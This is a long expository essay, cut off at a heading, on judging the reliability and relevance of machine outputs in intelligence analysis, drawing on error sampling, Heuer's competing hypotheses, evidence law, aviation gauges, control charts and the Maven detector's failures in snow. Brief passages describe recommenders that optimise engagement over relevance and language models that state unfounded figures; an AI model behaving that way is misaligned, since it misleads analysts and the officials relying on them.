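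An agency's own software can make one source look like two, even without an opponent's interference. If the software stores its summaries in the archive it searches, a later query may retrieve both a report and a summary of that report. The next summary can then present them as two sources in agreement. Linking each summary to its source reports and excluding summaries from source counts would prevent this.

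The analyst should therefore count observers instead of documents, and check who or what first saw the event each item describes. A photograph and an intercepted order can both support a claim because they began with different observations. If she can't trace several items to their origins, she is safer treating them as one until someone does. This will sometimes undervalue real agreement, especially between human sources whose identities an agency protects from its own analysts. The office that handles those sources can at least confirm whether two reports came from different people.

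### Checking outputs by sampling

An agency can learn how often its outputs are wrong without checking all of them. It needs a random sample and a dependable way to establish the truth. If analysts check 200 random outputs and find 20 wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, with an approximate 95% interval of

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 200) = 0.10 ± 0.042

The true rate is therefore probably between about 6% and 14%. Halving that range would take 800 checks instead of 200. The size of the pool hardly matters, so 200 random checks give nearly as precise an estimate for two million outputs as for 5,000. They are also more informative than thousands of corrections that analysts volunteer, because people report only the errors they notice.

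A perfect score on 100 checks still allows a true error rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, the chance of finding no errors in 100 checks would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives a quick estimate of this upper limit when no errors are found.

These figures assume that each check is a separate piece of evidence, which isn't true of two hundred boxes from ten hazy images. Reviewers should also judge each item without seeing the machine's answer or score, where they can, so that it doesn't influence their judgment.

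Agencies often check some kinds of output more than others, which is reasonable if they weight the results afterwards. Suppose reviewers find that five of 100 high-scoring outputs are wrong, as are 30 of 100 low-scoring ones. Pooling the two samples gives an error rate of 17.5%. But if 90% of all outputs have high scores, the correct figure is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30%, or 7.5%.

Checking only flagged cases measures precision but not how many targets the machine missed. Estimating misses requires examining cases it did not flag, and many of them when the target is rare. The launcher detector in the sparse region left 98,906 tiles unflagged, five of which held launchers. A random sample of 1,000 of those tiles would have only about a 5% chance of including even one of the five. An analyst who found none could conclude that at most about 0.3% of the unflagged tiles hold launchers, but that could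 still be nearly 300 tiles. Since the detector found 95, its hit rate could be as low as 24%. Reviewers would have to examine about 30,000 tiles to lower the limit to ten missed launchers.

Some ways of looking for misses take less work. Reviewers can sample more heavily among tiles that scored just below the threshold, provided they weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The agency can also park its own vehicles in similar terrain and count how many the detector finds, although its drivers may not hide them as an enemy would.

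Another way to estimate the detector's hit rate is to check it against launchers found by other means. If human sources have located 40 launchers and the detector had flagged 30 of them, its hit rate for that group is 75%, with a range of roughly 62% to 88%. This estimate will be too high if the launchers that people notice from the road are also the easiest to see from above. It also leaves out launchers that neither people nor satellites have found.

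## Relevance: whether a correct output bears on the decision

An agency can estimate how often its launcher detector's flags are correct by checking random samples of the output. But the minister wants to know whether a neighboring army is about to attack, and a correct flag may do little to answer that. People may call an output relevant because it matches a topic, distinguishes between rival explanations, or could change a decision.

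Search engines rank documents by topical match, which is how closely a document's words or meaning resemble the query. A launcher maintenance manual closely matches the query "missile launchers", but it would read the same whether or not an attack was coming. Diagnostic value is how well an output separates one explanation from its rivals. A field hospital's order for blood doesn't mention launchers, but if armies rarely stock blood for an exercise, the order is good evidence of something more serious than an exercise. Decision value is how much an output can be expected to improve someone's choice. An output has no decision value if every possible result would lead to the same choice.

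Software needs only a query and a document to compute a topical match. Diagnostic value also requires a list of explanations and a rough estimate of how often each would produce the evidence. Decision value requires the options open to the minister and how bad each mistake would be. Few tools have all this information, so they often use topical match in place of the other two measures.

### Evidence that fits both explanations

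Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists the hypotheses along the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then marks how well each item fits each hypothesis. An item that fits all of them equally well has no diagnostic value, however reliable it is. Heuer compared such evidence to a high temperature, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has. The analyst then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, because even a long list of supporting evidence may fit its rivals too.

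The likelihood ratio measures diagnostic value. Suppose launchers leave their garages in 80% of attack preparations and 40% of routine exercises, and the analyst is sure that one or the other is under way. If she knows for certain that the launchers have left, the likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 40, or 2. If she began with a 5% probability of attack preparations, the odds rise from 1:19 to 2:19, a probability of about 9.5%.

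Now suppose she has only a flag from the launcher detector, with its 95% hit rate and 1% false alarm rate. The detector can flag launchers that have left or raise a false alarm when they haven't, so both possibilities enter the calculation:

probability of a flag, given attack preparations = (0.80 × 0.95) + (0.20 × 0.01) = 0.762

probability of a flag, given an exercise = (0.40 × 0.95) + (0.60 × 0.01) = 0.386

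The ratio is now 1.97, and the probability of attack rises to 9.4%. A perfect detector would add only about a tenth of a percentage point. Even a poor detector, with a 70% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate, would raise the probability to 8.8%. No detector of launcher movements can achieve a ratio above 2 as long as the army takes its launchers out for 40% of exercises.

Other signs have different limits (all the figures are invented):

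| Sign | In attack preparations | In exercises | Likelihood ratio | Probability of attack, from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crews' leave cancelled | 90% | 90% | 1 | 5% |
| Launchers leave garages | 80% | 40% | 2 | 9.5% |
| Field hospital receives blood | 30% | 1% | 30 | 61% |

The blood delivery is by far the most diagnostic sign, and a better detector would help most with it. Suppose a program recognises blood deliveries in intercepted supply messages with the same 95% hit rate and 1% false alarm rate. Deliveries are so rare in exercises that about half of the program's flags during exercises would be false, and a flag would raise the probability of attack to 44%, instead of the 61% that follows from a confirmed delivery. With the poor detector's error rates, a flag would still raise it to 19%, about double the 9.5% that follows from knowing for certain that the launchers have left. An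 agency with money for one improvement should therefore consider which signs its detectors cover before considering their accuracy.

The percentages in such a table are hard to estimate. An army may hold dozens of exercises in a decade, so analysts can count how often the launchers came out. But they may have one attack to study, or none, so the 80% is a judgement. The army can also change the ratio on purpose. If it starts taking the launchers out for every exercise, their departure will soon be almost no evidence of an attack, even though the detector works as well as before.

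### When no result would change the choice

Decision theorists calculate the value of information by comparing two expected losses:

value of information = expected loss from the best choice now − expected loss from choosing after the result

Suppose the minister must decide tonight whether to evacuate the embassy. Evacuating means a loss of 1 unit, and leaving the staff there during an attack means a loss of 100. With a 5% chance of attack, staying has an expected loss of 5, so he should evacuate. Even a perfectly reliable report on the launchers would not change that decision. If they have left, the probability of attack is 9.5% and staying has an expected loss of 9.5. If they are still in their garages, the probability falls to 1.7%, but staying has an expected loss of 1.7, which is still more than the loss from evacuating. The report is therefore worth nothing to him, and this holds whenever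 the loss in an attack is more than 58 times the loss from evacuating.

He also has to decide whether to move a brigade to the border. Moving it means losing 7 units but would prevent a loss of 100. He should leave it at 5% but move it at 9.5%, so the same report can change this decision.

| What the minister knows before deciding on the brigade | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 5.00 |
| The detector's result | 4.02 |
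| For certain, whether the launchers have left | 3.94 |
| For certain, whether an attack is coming | 0.35 |

The detector's result cuts the expected loss by about a fifth. A perfect detector would improve on it by only 0.08 units.

Two reports that each have zero value alone can still change the decision together. If the launchers are in their garages and an independent report halves the odds of attack again, the probability drops to 0.9%, and the minister should keep the embassy open. An analyst who discarded each report because it couldn't change the decision by itself would miss this.

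A report can also have several readers. The informant known as Curve Ball was arguably the most important source for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants. Before the 2003 invasion, the only American intelligence official to have met him raised doubts about his credibility. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) quotes the deputy chief of the CIA's Iraqi Task Force as replying that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". He added that they still owed somebody a sentence or two of warning. He may have been right about the president's choice, but legislators and allied governments had their own choices to make, and an analyst who drops a finding because one reader won't act on it also withholds it from the others.

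### Clicks in place of relevance

Some agencies want software to choose which reports each analyst reads. The Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, an American research centre for intelligence work, has asked researchers to automate a "tailored daily report", which would resemble the President's Daily Brief but serve one worker in the intelligence community. Software that selects items without waiting for a query is called a recommender. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (2023), a review of what recommenders might do to intelligence analysis, explains that relevance depends on a user's goals and circumstances, which a computer can't observe directly. Most recommenders therefore rely on engagement, such as clicks, time spent on an item and likes.

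Engagement is a reasonable measure of relevance only up to a point. People tend to look longest at what they need, but an analyst may also spend six minutes puzzling over a badly translated report and four seconds on a line about a blood delivery before she picks up the telephone. A program that learned from her reading time would send her more badly translated reports.

Clicks also reflect the order of the list, since analysts mostly open items near the top. If they open the first item 60% of the time and the fifth 15% of the time, regardless of content, a report in first place will get four times as many clicks as an equally useful one in fifth. Engineers can correct for this by comparing each item's clicks with the number its position would normally attract. In this example, both reports get the number expected for their positions.

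Analysts' influence on each other is harder to correct for. If one analyst's click moves a report up everyone else's list, a whole office may read the same few reports. Five analysts who then agree that the army is only exercising have not reached that view independently, and a manager who treats their agreement as five separate judgments will be too confident.

Recommenders may also narrow what each person reads over time. In many simulations, users' preferences shift towards whatever they have just seen, the program responds to the new preferences, and the range of material shrinks. This result depends partly on the assumption that preferences shift in this way, and the evidence from real platforms is mixed. When researchers paid people to leave social media for several weeks, polarisation fell in some settings and rose in others. Nobody has shown that recommenders narrow analysts' reading,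 but the damage would be serious if they did, because an analyst who expects an exercise would see mostly reports consistent with one.

A common remedy is to make the program vary its recommendations. But the program usually measures variety by how much the texts differ, which has little to do with their diagnostic value. Reports on cancelled leave, extra trains and radio traffic look varied, yet all of them may fit an exercise as well as an attack. Two reports on a field hospital may be nearly identical except on whether the blood arrived, and that difference could help tell an attack from an exercise. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* raises the more promising possibility of letting analysts ask for evidence against their current view. Analysts would have to remember to ask, though, and few people adjust the controls on the recommenders they already use.

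The alternative is to collect a better signal than clicks. Trained reviewers could rate a sample of the recommender's choices for analytic quality, and a second model could learn to predict those ratings for the remaining items. YouTube and Facebook already predict users' survey answers in much the same way. The ratings would be expensive, and it isn't clear who in an agency would supply them. Reviewers would also have to rate some items that the recommender rejected, to check for misses.

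Summaries raise the same problem inside a document. A language model that isn't told which decision a summary is for has to rely on general signs of importance, such as how many of the reports mention a point. Suppose eleven reports describe launchers leaving their garages and one mentions the blood delivery. If the eleven describe the same departure, their combined likelihood ratio is about 2, while the single report's is 30. A summary that allocated space by number of mentions would give more space to the weaker evidence. An analyst can reduce this risk by giving the model the rival hypotheses and asking which reports would be surprising under each. The agency can also plant a highly diagnostic item in sets of routine reports and count how often the summaries keep it.

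### Relevance in the analysts' own standards

The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, which governs written analysis by American intelligence analysts, has nine tradecraft standards. The fifth is that a product "demonstrates customer relevance and addresses implications", where the customer is the official who will use it. This is a loose form of decision value, since a product can address implications without naming any choice that depends on them. The fourth standard, on considering alternatives, comes closest to diagnostic value. A topical match alone would not meet either standard.

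Marcoci and colleagues ran two experiments on how consistently people apply the nine standards. With a little training, evaluators agreed with each other more, and their scores came closer to those of experts. This is encouraging for using such ratings to train a recommender. However, the reports they scored addressed hypothetical reasoning problems that included all the information needed to solve them. No evaluator had to work out what a real official was about to decide, which is the hard part of judging relevance.

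An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that the standards need reform because officials can now get analysis from many commercial suppliers. It notes that relevance is fifth of the nine standards, on the sixth page of an eight-page document, so analysts might conclude that it isn't a primary concern. It cites Sherman Kent, who helped found the profession in the United States and saw intelligence as knowledge for the purpose of action. On this view, an accurate assessment that arrives after the decision is useless.

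A standard's place in a list is weak evidence of how seriously anyone takes it. The argument about what analysts have to give up is stronger. The article accepts that timeliness and relevance will sometimes conflict with rigor and completeness, and it leaves analysts and managers to handle this. The brigade example gives them one way to do so. If the minister must decide by six o'clock, a further check is worth making only if it can finish by then and might move the probability across the point at which he would change his mind.

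The article also says that without regular contact between analysts and officials, judging relevance "becomes an exercise in guesswork". This seems right, and it matters more when software does the sorting. An analyst who has misunderstood the minister's question can correct herself at the next meeting, but a ranking program built around the same misunderstanding will keep sorting every report by it until someone changes the program.

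### What courts ask of expert evidence

Courts have had to separate reliability from relevance more formally. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1993), a US Supreme Court case about the drug Bendectin, settled how federal judges should screen scientific evidence. Judges must ensure that such evidence is "not only relevant, but reliable". The opinion uses "fit" for the link between the science and the disputed fact, and gives the phases of the moon as an example. Astronomy can establish whether a night was dark, which helps if darkness is in dispute. The same astronomy, though just as reliable, doesn't help a jury decide whether someone behaved irrationally because the moon was full, unless other evidence supports that connection.

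Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now contains the test. The U.S. Code's *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023) requires the party offering an expert to show that four things are more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
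- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The first requirement concerns relevance, and the last concerns both relevance and reliability, because a sound method can still go wrong in a particular case. The standard for helpfulness is low. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the committee that revised the rule in 2023 rejected some courts' stricter view that testimony must "appreciably help".

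The general legal standard for relevance is lower still. Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case any more or less probable, which means its likelihood ratio only has to differ from 1. A launcher flag with a ratio of 1.97 would easily qualify. Courts can use such a low standard because a trial concerns a few disputed facts and a jury has days to weigh them. An analyst with 900 sites to review before evening needs a much higher standard for relevance. She can be more lenient than a judge about reliability, though, because she can keep a doubtful report on file and give it little weight, while a judge must either admit it or exclude it.

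Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on software, but it doesn't clearly apply when nobody with expertise testifies. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) carries the abstract of an article by law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who notes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. A federal advisory committee tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707. Its first version would have applied Rule 702's four requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if a human witness giving the same conclusion would have had to meet them.

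The proposal has not become law. The committee published it for comment from August 2025 to February 2026, over the Justice Department's dissent. The department predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation" in a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Trial lawyers objected that the rule could catch evidence courts routinely admit, such as location data and surveillance footage, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Other critics feared that only wealthy parties could afford the experts. On the other side, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

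In May 2026 the committee decided not to proceed with the rule and redrafted it for further study. The committee's chair, Furman (2026), sets out the new draft in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. It would cover "artificial intelligence" and ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. The accompanying note tells judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system "in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case at hand". An analyst faces the same question when she chooses a class of past cases for a snowy tile. In exceptional circumstances, other proof, such as validation tests, could replace the expert, but only for the requirements on data, methods and application. The exception does not cover helpfulness, presumably because a developer's advance tests cannot establish whether an output helps with a particular dispute.

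Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panellists invited to the committee's meeting on 15 October 2026 struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026). Even if they revive it, the rule is years away. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

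### Whether software can judge relevance

Many analysts would say that relevance is wholly a human judgement. Whether an output is relevant to a minister's decision depends on what he is trying to achieve, which risks he can accept and what his cabinet has already ruled out, and software doesn't have that information.

This is true of decision value but less so of diagnostic value. Once someone has named the hypotheses, a program can count launcher movements in ten years of imagery, and will probably estimate how often launchers leave their garages during exercises better than an analyst working from memory. The program could also search the records for signs that distinguish the hypotheses better than launcher movements do.

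Software can even help name the hypotheses. Suppose the analyst has considered only an attack and an exercise, and a language model suggests that the army might instead expect to be attacked and be dispersing its launchers to protect them. She gives this explanation a prior probability of 10%, leaving 5% for an attack and 85% for an exercise, and judges that launchers would leave their garages in 95% of such dispersals. When they do leave, the probability of an attack rises to 8.4%, but the probability of a defensive dispersal rises to 20%. That changes the decision as well as the estimate, because moving a brigade to the border might confirm a frightened neighbour's fears. The model could then propose a sign that distinguishes an attack from a defensive dispersal, such as bridging equipment moving forward, which an attacker needs and a defender usually doesn't. The analyst still had to decide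 that the suggestion deserved 10%, but the software arguably helped her judge relevance.

The Cipher Brief's article goes further, claiming that AI tools can now test alternative hypotheses "at scale", but it gives no figures on how well they do it. A program that compares fifty hypotheses with six reports has no more evidence than an analyst who compares three hypotheses with the same reports, and a few of the fifty will fit all six reports by chance. Vague hypotheses fit best because little evidence could count against them. Heuer's rule of looking for evidence that disproves a hypothesis offers some protection, provided the tool must state in advance what it would not expect to see under each hypothesis.

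The percentages in the grid may also be unfounded. A language model asked how often field hospitals receive blood during exercises may answer "1%" even if it has no basis for the figure. If the true share were 10%, the likelihood ratio would be 3 instead of 30, and the probability of attack would reach 14% instead of 61%. The analyst should therefore ask which past exercises each percentage is based on, and treat it as a guess if there are none. An agency could test such a tool on old crises by hiding the outcomes and checking whether the signs it proposed would have distinguished the real attacks from the false alarms. The agency would have to use cases from its own files, because a language model was probably trained on accounts of how famous crises ended.

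No such test covers the choice itself. If the minister is considering a naval blockade but has told nobody, both the analyst and the software will classify a report on the depth of the harbour as irrelevant.

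## Warning limits: what would carry over from mechanical systems

A launcher count that bears directly on a minister's decision may still be wrong because snow fell overnight. The analyst may not know that snow affects the detector, and the output on her screen looks the same as it did in summer. Similarly, pilots can't inspect an engine in flight, so they watch a few gauges with coloured marks that show when to act. If machine conclusions had comparable marks, an analyst could use the conclusions without understanding the software. Whether this would work depends on what the marks on real instruments do.

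### The marks on an engine gauge

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Guidelines on the Marking of Aircraft Powerplant Instruments (Displays)* (1985) give each colour a fixed meaning. Green marks normal operation, and yellow marks a takeoff or cautionary range in which the flight manual permits limited operation. Red means the engine is beyond its authorised limits and the crew must take a specific action, which the manual should describe in detail. eCFR's *Powerplant instruments*, the current US rule for helicopters and other rotorcraft, still requires the red line and the yellow range but lets manufacturers leave the normal range unmarked.

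Manufacturers must establish and demonstrate these limits during type certification, when the regulator approves a design. The marks on the gauge may be stricter than the limits on the engine's own certificate, but not looser.

*The Right Stuff for AI* (O'Connor, 2023) describes how flight testers approach the limits of a whole aircraft from the safe side. O'Connor is a US Space Force officer and former flight test engineer. Testers begin in the "heart of the envelope", where they have the most confidence in the design. They taxi the aircraft slowly, then fast, and the first flight is often only a trip around the landing pattern. They then try harder conditions one step at a time until they have shown that the aircraft is safe at the limits of its design. Ordinary crews get operating limitations based on the results. An operating envelope, in this sense, is the range of conditions in which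 testers have shown that a system performs as stated.

Many of the limits depend on circumstances. If a twin-engined helicopter loses one engine, its crew may draw extra power from the other for 30 minutes at one setting, or for two and a half minutes at a higher one. Other brief limits apply when starting an engine. The gauge for carburettor air temperature has a yellow arc over the band where ice is most likely to form, and it may have green on both sides. It measures a dangerous condition rather than damage, so the pilot can act before ice forms. Of the engine gauges, this is probably the best model for a detector that fails in snow.

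### The lines on a control chart

Factories use limits to detect when a process has changed. Suppose a machine cuts bolts, and the average length of each small sample varies around 50 mm with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm. An engineer plots these averages in order on a control chart and draws warning lines two standard deviations from the centre (49.8 and 50.2 mm) and action lines three standard deviations away (49.7 and 50.3 mm). LIMSWiki's *Control chart* lists one sequence of responses to a signal: stop production, quarantine and check every item, adjust the process, check five consecutive samples, and continue.

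If the averages follow a normal distribution and nothing has changed, 4.55% of them will fall outside the warning lines by chance, or about one in 22. Only 0.27% will fall outside the action lines, or about one in 370. The action lines are wider, so they are slower to reveal a real change. If a worn tool shifts the average by 0.1 mm, about one sample in six will cross a warning line, but only one in 44 will cross an action line.

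Some practitioners dislike narrow lines because they lead people to adjust machines that were working properly. One reader of Quality Digest proposed calling them "tampering limits". The same page quotes an estimate that a point beyond three standard deviations reflects a real change about 90% of the time. That percentage depends on how often real changes occur, so it can't be the same for every process. For example, a shift of three standard deviations puts half of the affected samples beyond the line. The 90% is about right if such a shift affects 5% of samples, but the figure drops to about 16% if it affects one in 1,000.

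Engineers calculate control limits from a process's own past variation. For a machine that cuts bolts, a point outside the limits therefore suggests that something has changed, not that the bolts are unsafe. A machine that had always cut its bolts too short could stay within its limits for years, and so could a detector that had always missed launchers under trees.

### A bound on an error nobody can see

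Satellite navigation has a third kind of limit, based on a quality engineers call integrity. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an article in an online navigation encyclopedia, defines it as a measure of how far users can trust the information to be correct, and includes the system's ability to warn them in time when they shouldn't navigate by it.

A pilot can't observe the error in the aircraft's position during normal flight because the true position is unknown. The receiver therefore computes a protection level, a bound that the error has only a very small chance of exceeding. Each operation has an alert limit, the largest error it can tolerate. When the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the pilot should not use the system for that operation, even if the true error is small. Another requirement, the time to alert, sets how quickly the warning must come.

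Suppose an approach to a runway tolerates a sideways error of 40 metres.

| True error | Computed bound | Warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 25 m | No | The pilot uses a good position |
| 3 m | 60 m | Yes | The pilot gives up a good position |
| 30 m | 25 m | No | Misleading information, within the tolerance |
| 45 m | 25 m | No | Hazardously misleading information |

The pilot never sees the first column. A 60-metre bound that rules out this approach might be adequate in mid-ocean, where the nearest obstacle is far away.

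Integrity is a much stricter requirement than accuracy. Civil aviation tends to state accuracy as the error that 95% of measurements stay within. According to Navipedia, the percentages for integrity range from 99.999% to 99.9999999%, because the remaining cases could kill people.

### The parts of a limit

All three examples have the same six parts.

| Part | Engine gauge | Control chart | Navigation receiver |
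|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored quantity | Temperature, pressure or speed | Average length of sampled bolts | Computed bound on position error |
| Link to failure | Excess heat or stress damages the engine | A worn tool shifts the average | A large error can bring the aircraft too close to an obstacle |
| Tested value with a margin | Limit demonstrated in certification, sometimes with a stricter mark | Two or three standard deviations of past variation | Alert limit for the operation, compared with a cautious bound |
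| Indication | Yellow and red marks | A point beyond a line | An alert within a set time |
| Prescribed response | The action in the flight manual | Further checks or a halt in production | Stop using the system for that operation |
| Someone answerable for changes | Manufacturer and regulator | Quality engineer | Satellite operators, receiver makers and regulators |

*Inside GNSS* describes documents in which satellite operators commit to stated levels of performance, so that users can model what the service will provide. If an operator changed its satellites without updating the document, every receiver that relied on it could compute an error bound that was too small.

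A detector's confidence score, coloured red below 0.5, would have only two of the six parts of a warning limit: a quantity and an indication. A developer would still have to show that the score tracks errors in current conditions and test where the threshold should be. The agency would have to tell analysts what to do when a score falls below the threshold and name someone to revise it.

### Who has proposed this for AI

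O'Connor proposes that an AI system's envelope cover both where people use it and how it may behave. Software could enforce the limits, or at least alert operators to a breach, and human procedures could add protection. He wants people to keep testing the system, its limits and their own assumptions as all of these change.

O'Connor cautions that an AI system's envelope may have many more dimensions than an aircraft's, and may keep changing if the system keeps learning. The same input can also produce different outputs for no visible reason. He doesn't know whether the difficulty lies in AI itself, in a lack of instruments for measuring it, or in a lack of the decades of experience that aviation testers have. Because he writes about AI in general, he doesn't specify what an intelligence analyst should monitor or at what value she should stop.

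Other military writing raises the same concern. *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface*, a list of research topics from the US Air Force's Air University, covers when people should and shouldn't trust AI. It summarises a 2025 thesis by Michael Brode, who argues that trust should depend on a system's reliability and its operating environment, and that operators should train both with and without automation. Another Air University list includes a question about the limits of AI in irregular warfare and has O'Connor's article among its readings. Neither list proposes a gauge or compares those limits to marks on an instrument. Agencies may have developed the idea further in private, so public writing is a poor guide to how common it is.

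### The argument in six premises

The case for giving machine conclusions warning limits can be set out like this:

1. People can safely use a machine they don't understand if a limit warns them in time to stop relying on it.
2. Software that draws conclusions works well in some conditions and badly in others.
3. Some quantity that people can monitor changes when the software's errors become more common.
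4. Testers can find the value of that quantity at which the errors become unacceptable.
5. That value remains correct between the test and the day of use.
6. A user who receives the warning has a better option than carrying on.

If all six hold, preset limits would make machine conclusions safer to use. An agency would have a warning limit and a stricter action limit. At the action limit, the analyst would not be allowed to use the conclusion, or the system would have to stop or hand over.

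Aviation supports the first premise, although its safety is not due to gauges alone, since airlines also maintain their engines and train their crews. The other five premises need evidence about software.

### Maven in the snow

Well-known support for the second premise comes from Maven, a Pentagon program that began in 2017 with drone video. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) cites a 2024 Bloomberg report that the software correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in near-perfect conditions, but only 30% of the time in falling snow. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time.

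A drop of that size could badly mislead an analyst. If these percentages were hit rates, the software would find about 18 of 30 tanks in a field on a clear day and nine in snow. An analyst who compared the two counts might report that half the tanks had left.

Toh and Ayoub don't give the number of images or the false alarm rate, and they don't say what counted as a correct identification or whether the soldiers saw the same images. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, told The Wire China in 2026 that the team found it hard to compare algorithms with people, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The 84% may come from a later or separate test.

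Accounts of Maven's early accuracy also disagree. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report of about 80% accuracy after a week of combat trials. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, says that more than half of the early detections were wrong. Both could be true if the 80% included scenes correctly marked as empty, but neither account explains how its figure was calculated.

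Manson told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. In Ukraine, the algorithms couldn't recognise objects in snow or tell which tanks had lost their turrets, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The scores began to recover after the military collected new satellite images and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms.

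The 2024 figures therefore show that a change in the weather can halve a detector's performance, but not how today's version of Maven performs in snow. Manson describes a more recent algorithm that can recognise a Chinese destroyer, though a drop of spray on the lens of a boat's only camera can still interfere with tracking. She gives no current accuracy figure, but says that accuracy at sea "is not where anyone would want it to be". CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that the wider Maven software helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war in Iran. That figure measures use and speed, not accuracy. Manson told NPR (2026) that she had heard claims that people can control the errors rather well, and said that these claims need continual testing.

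Even perfect figures for clear weather and snow would not be enough to set a limit, because they would not show whether a light dusting causes none of the extra errors or most of them. The agency would also have to choose what to measure. Toh and Ayoub refer to falling snow, which obscures the view, while Manson describes objects in snow, which also changes the background. If falling snow causes the errors, the agency should monitor visibility. But if snow on the ground causes them, a visibility gauge would give no warning on the clear morning after a storm, when the detector was at its worst.

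### Conditions nobody listed

Before testers can find an unacceptable value, they need to know which conditions to vary, and a detector has far more relevant conditions than an engine. Ten conditions, such as snow cover, sun angle and vehicle type, with three levels each, make 59,049 combinations. At 100 test images per combination, an agency would need almost six million images with known contents. Missy Cummings, a researcher quoted in Defense One, calls an algorithm brittle when it can't adapt to conditions outside "a narrow set of assumptions". Developers of driverless cars can widen that set by collecting more data, but armed forces may have many overhead images and very few from other angles.

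Flight testers set limits without listing every condition. They start with a small envelope in which they have shown that the aircraft is safe, and crews may not fly outside it until testers have done so first. An agency could do the same by treating every untested combination of conditions as outside the envelope. If nobody had tested a detector in a dust storm, the agency could exclude dust storms without having to predict that they cause errors.

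This works for conditions that somebody records. Before the war in Ukraine, a tester might not have thought to record whether a tank still had its turret. Software can also measure how much a new image differs from the test images, which may reveal a condition that nobody thought to record. But the software can still rate a badly degraded image as similar to the test images, as in the cloud experiments by Lehmann and colleagues.

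An envelope that includes only tested conditions may exclude the first days of a war, when the enemy uses new equipment in places where nobody has tested the detector. Under a strict limit, analysts would then lose the detector's help when they had the most images to review.

### Errors with no symptoms

The third premise is the hardest to defend by analogy with engines. An overheating engine shows a high temperature on its gauge before it fails, but a wrong label looks the same as a right one. The Air Force program reported 90% confidence on a task it mostly failed, so a gauge based on its confidence score would have shown a normal reading.

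Navigation engineers have already had to deal with errors that a pilot would not notice. A receiver needs signals from four satellites to calculate a position. With a fifth, it can check whether the measurements agree, which can expose a single faulty signal. An analyst can similarly check whether a detector's count agrees with evidence from a separate source, such as fuel deliveries to the airfield.

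Navigation is also the closer model because its alerts protect a person from acting on bad information, which is what an analyst needs, while an engine gauge mainly protects a machine from damage. Its alert limit depends on the operation, just as the error an analyst can accept depends on the decision. Suppose a detector counts fourteen transport aircraft, and tests in similar conditions show that its counts are rarely off by more than four. The true number is then probably at least ten. That is good enough if the minister would act on anything above eight, but if he would act only on twelve or more, the same count needs a warning.

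The guarantee doesn't carry over as well as the design. An agency that checked 300,000 random outputs and found no errors could claim an error rate below about one in 100,000, the loosest integrity level Navipedia gives. No agency is likely to do that for each season and type of terrain. Navigation engineers supplement failure counts with models of how satellite clocks, orbits and the atmosphere produce errors, with operators' commitments and, for GPS, with decades of service history. Nobody has a comparable model of how a neural network mistakes a lorry for a launcher. An agency with 200 checks might set a limit that catches a rise in errors from 5% to 20%, but it couldn't justify promising that a wrong conclusion will almost never get through without a warning.

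### When the gauge is wrong

A gauge can also fail. Air University's list summarises a paper by Shannon Beers on the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software pushed the nose down based on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the airflow. When that sensor gave false readings, the pilots faced repeated nose-down commands and contradictory warnings, and they had not been trained for either. Boeing had left the system out of the flight manuals. A thesis by Justin Gates in the same list discusses Air France flight 447, whose autopilot disconnected after a sudden loss of airspeed data, leaving a crew who were poorly prepared to fly manually.

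Aviation's usual remedy, which Navipedia describes as common practice, is to make the integrity mechanism completely independent of the parts of the system it checks. For a detector, this would rule out using its own confidence score as the only gauge, or treating two gauges that rely on the same images as independent. The agency could get snow cover data from a weather service and have a separate team check how many recent flags were right.

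Independence doesn't help if a working gauge measures the wrong thing. Suppose an agency monitors the share of recent flags that prove false and sets an action limit at 20%. In the region where launchers are common, about 9% of the launcher detector's flags are false. If the enemy then moves most of the launchers away, the share could rise to 91%, as in the region where launchers are sparse. That would far exceed the limit, even though the detector's hit rate and false alarm rate haven't changed. The warning would still be useful to an analyst reading a flag, because the flag is now much less likely to be correct. But engineers who took the warning to mean a fault could spend weeks retraining a detector that was working as well as before. To distinguish a fault from a change in the number of launchers, they would also need to test the detector on a fixed set of images.

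### An opponent who knows the limits

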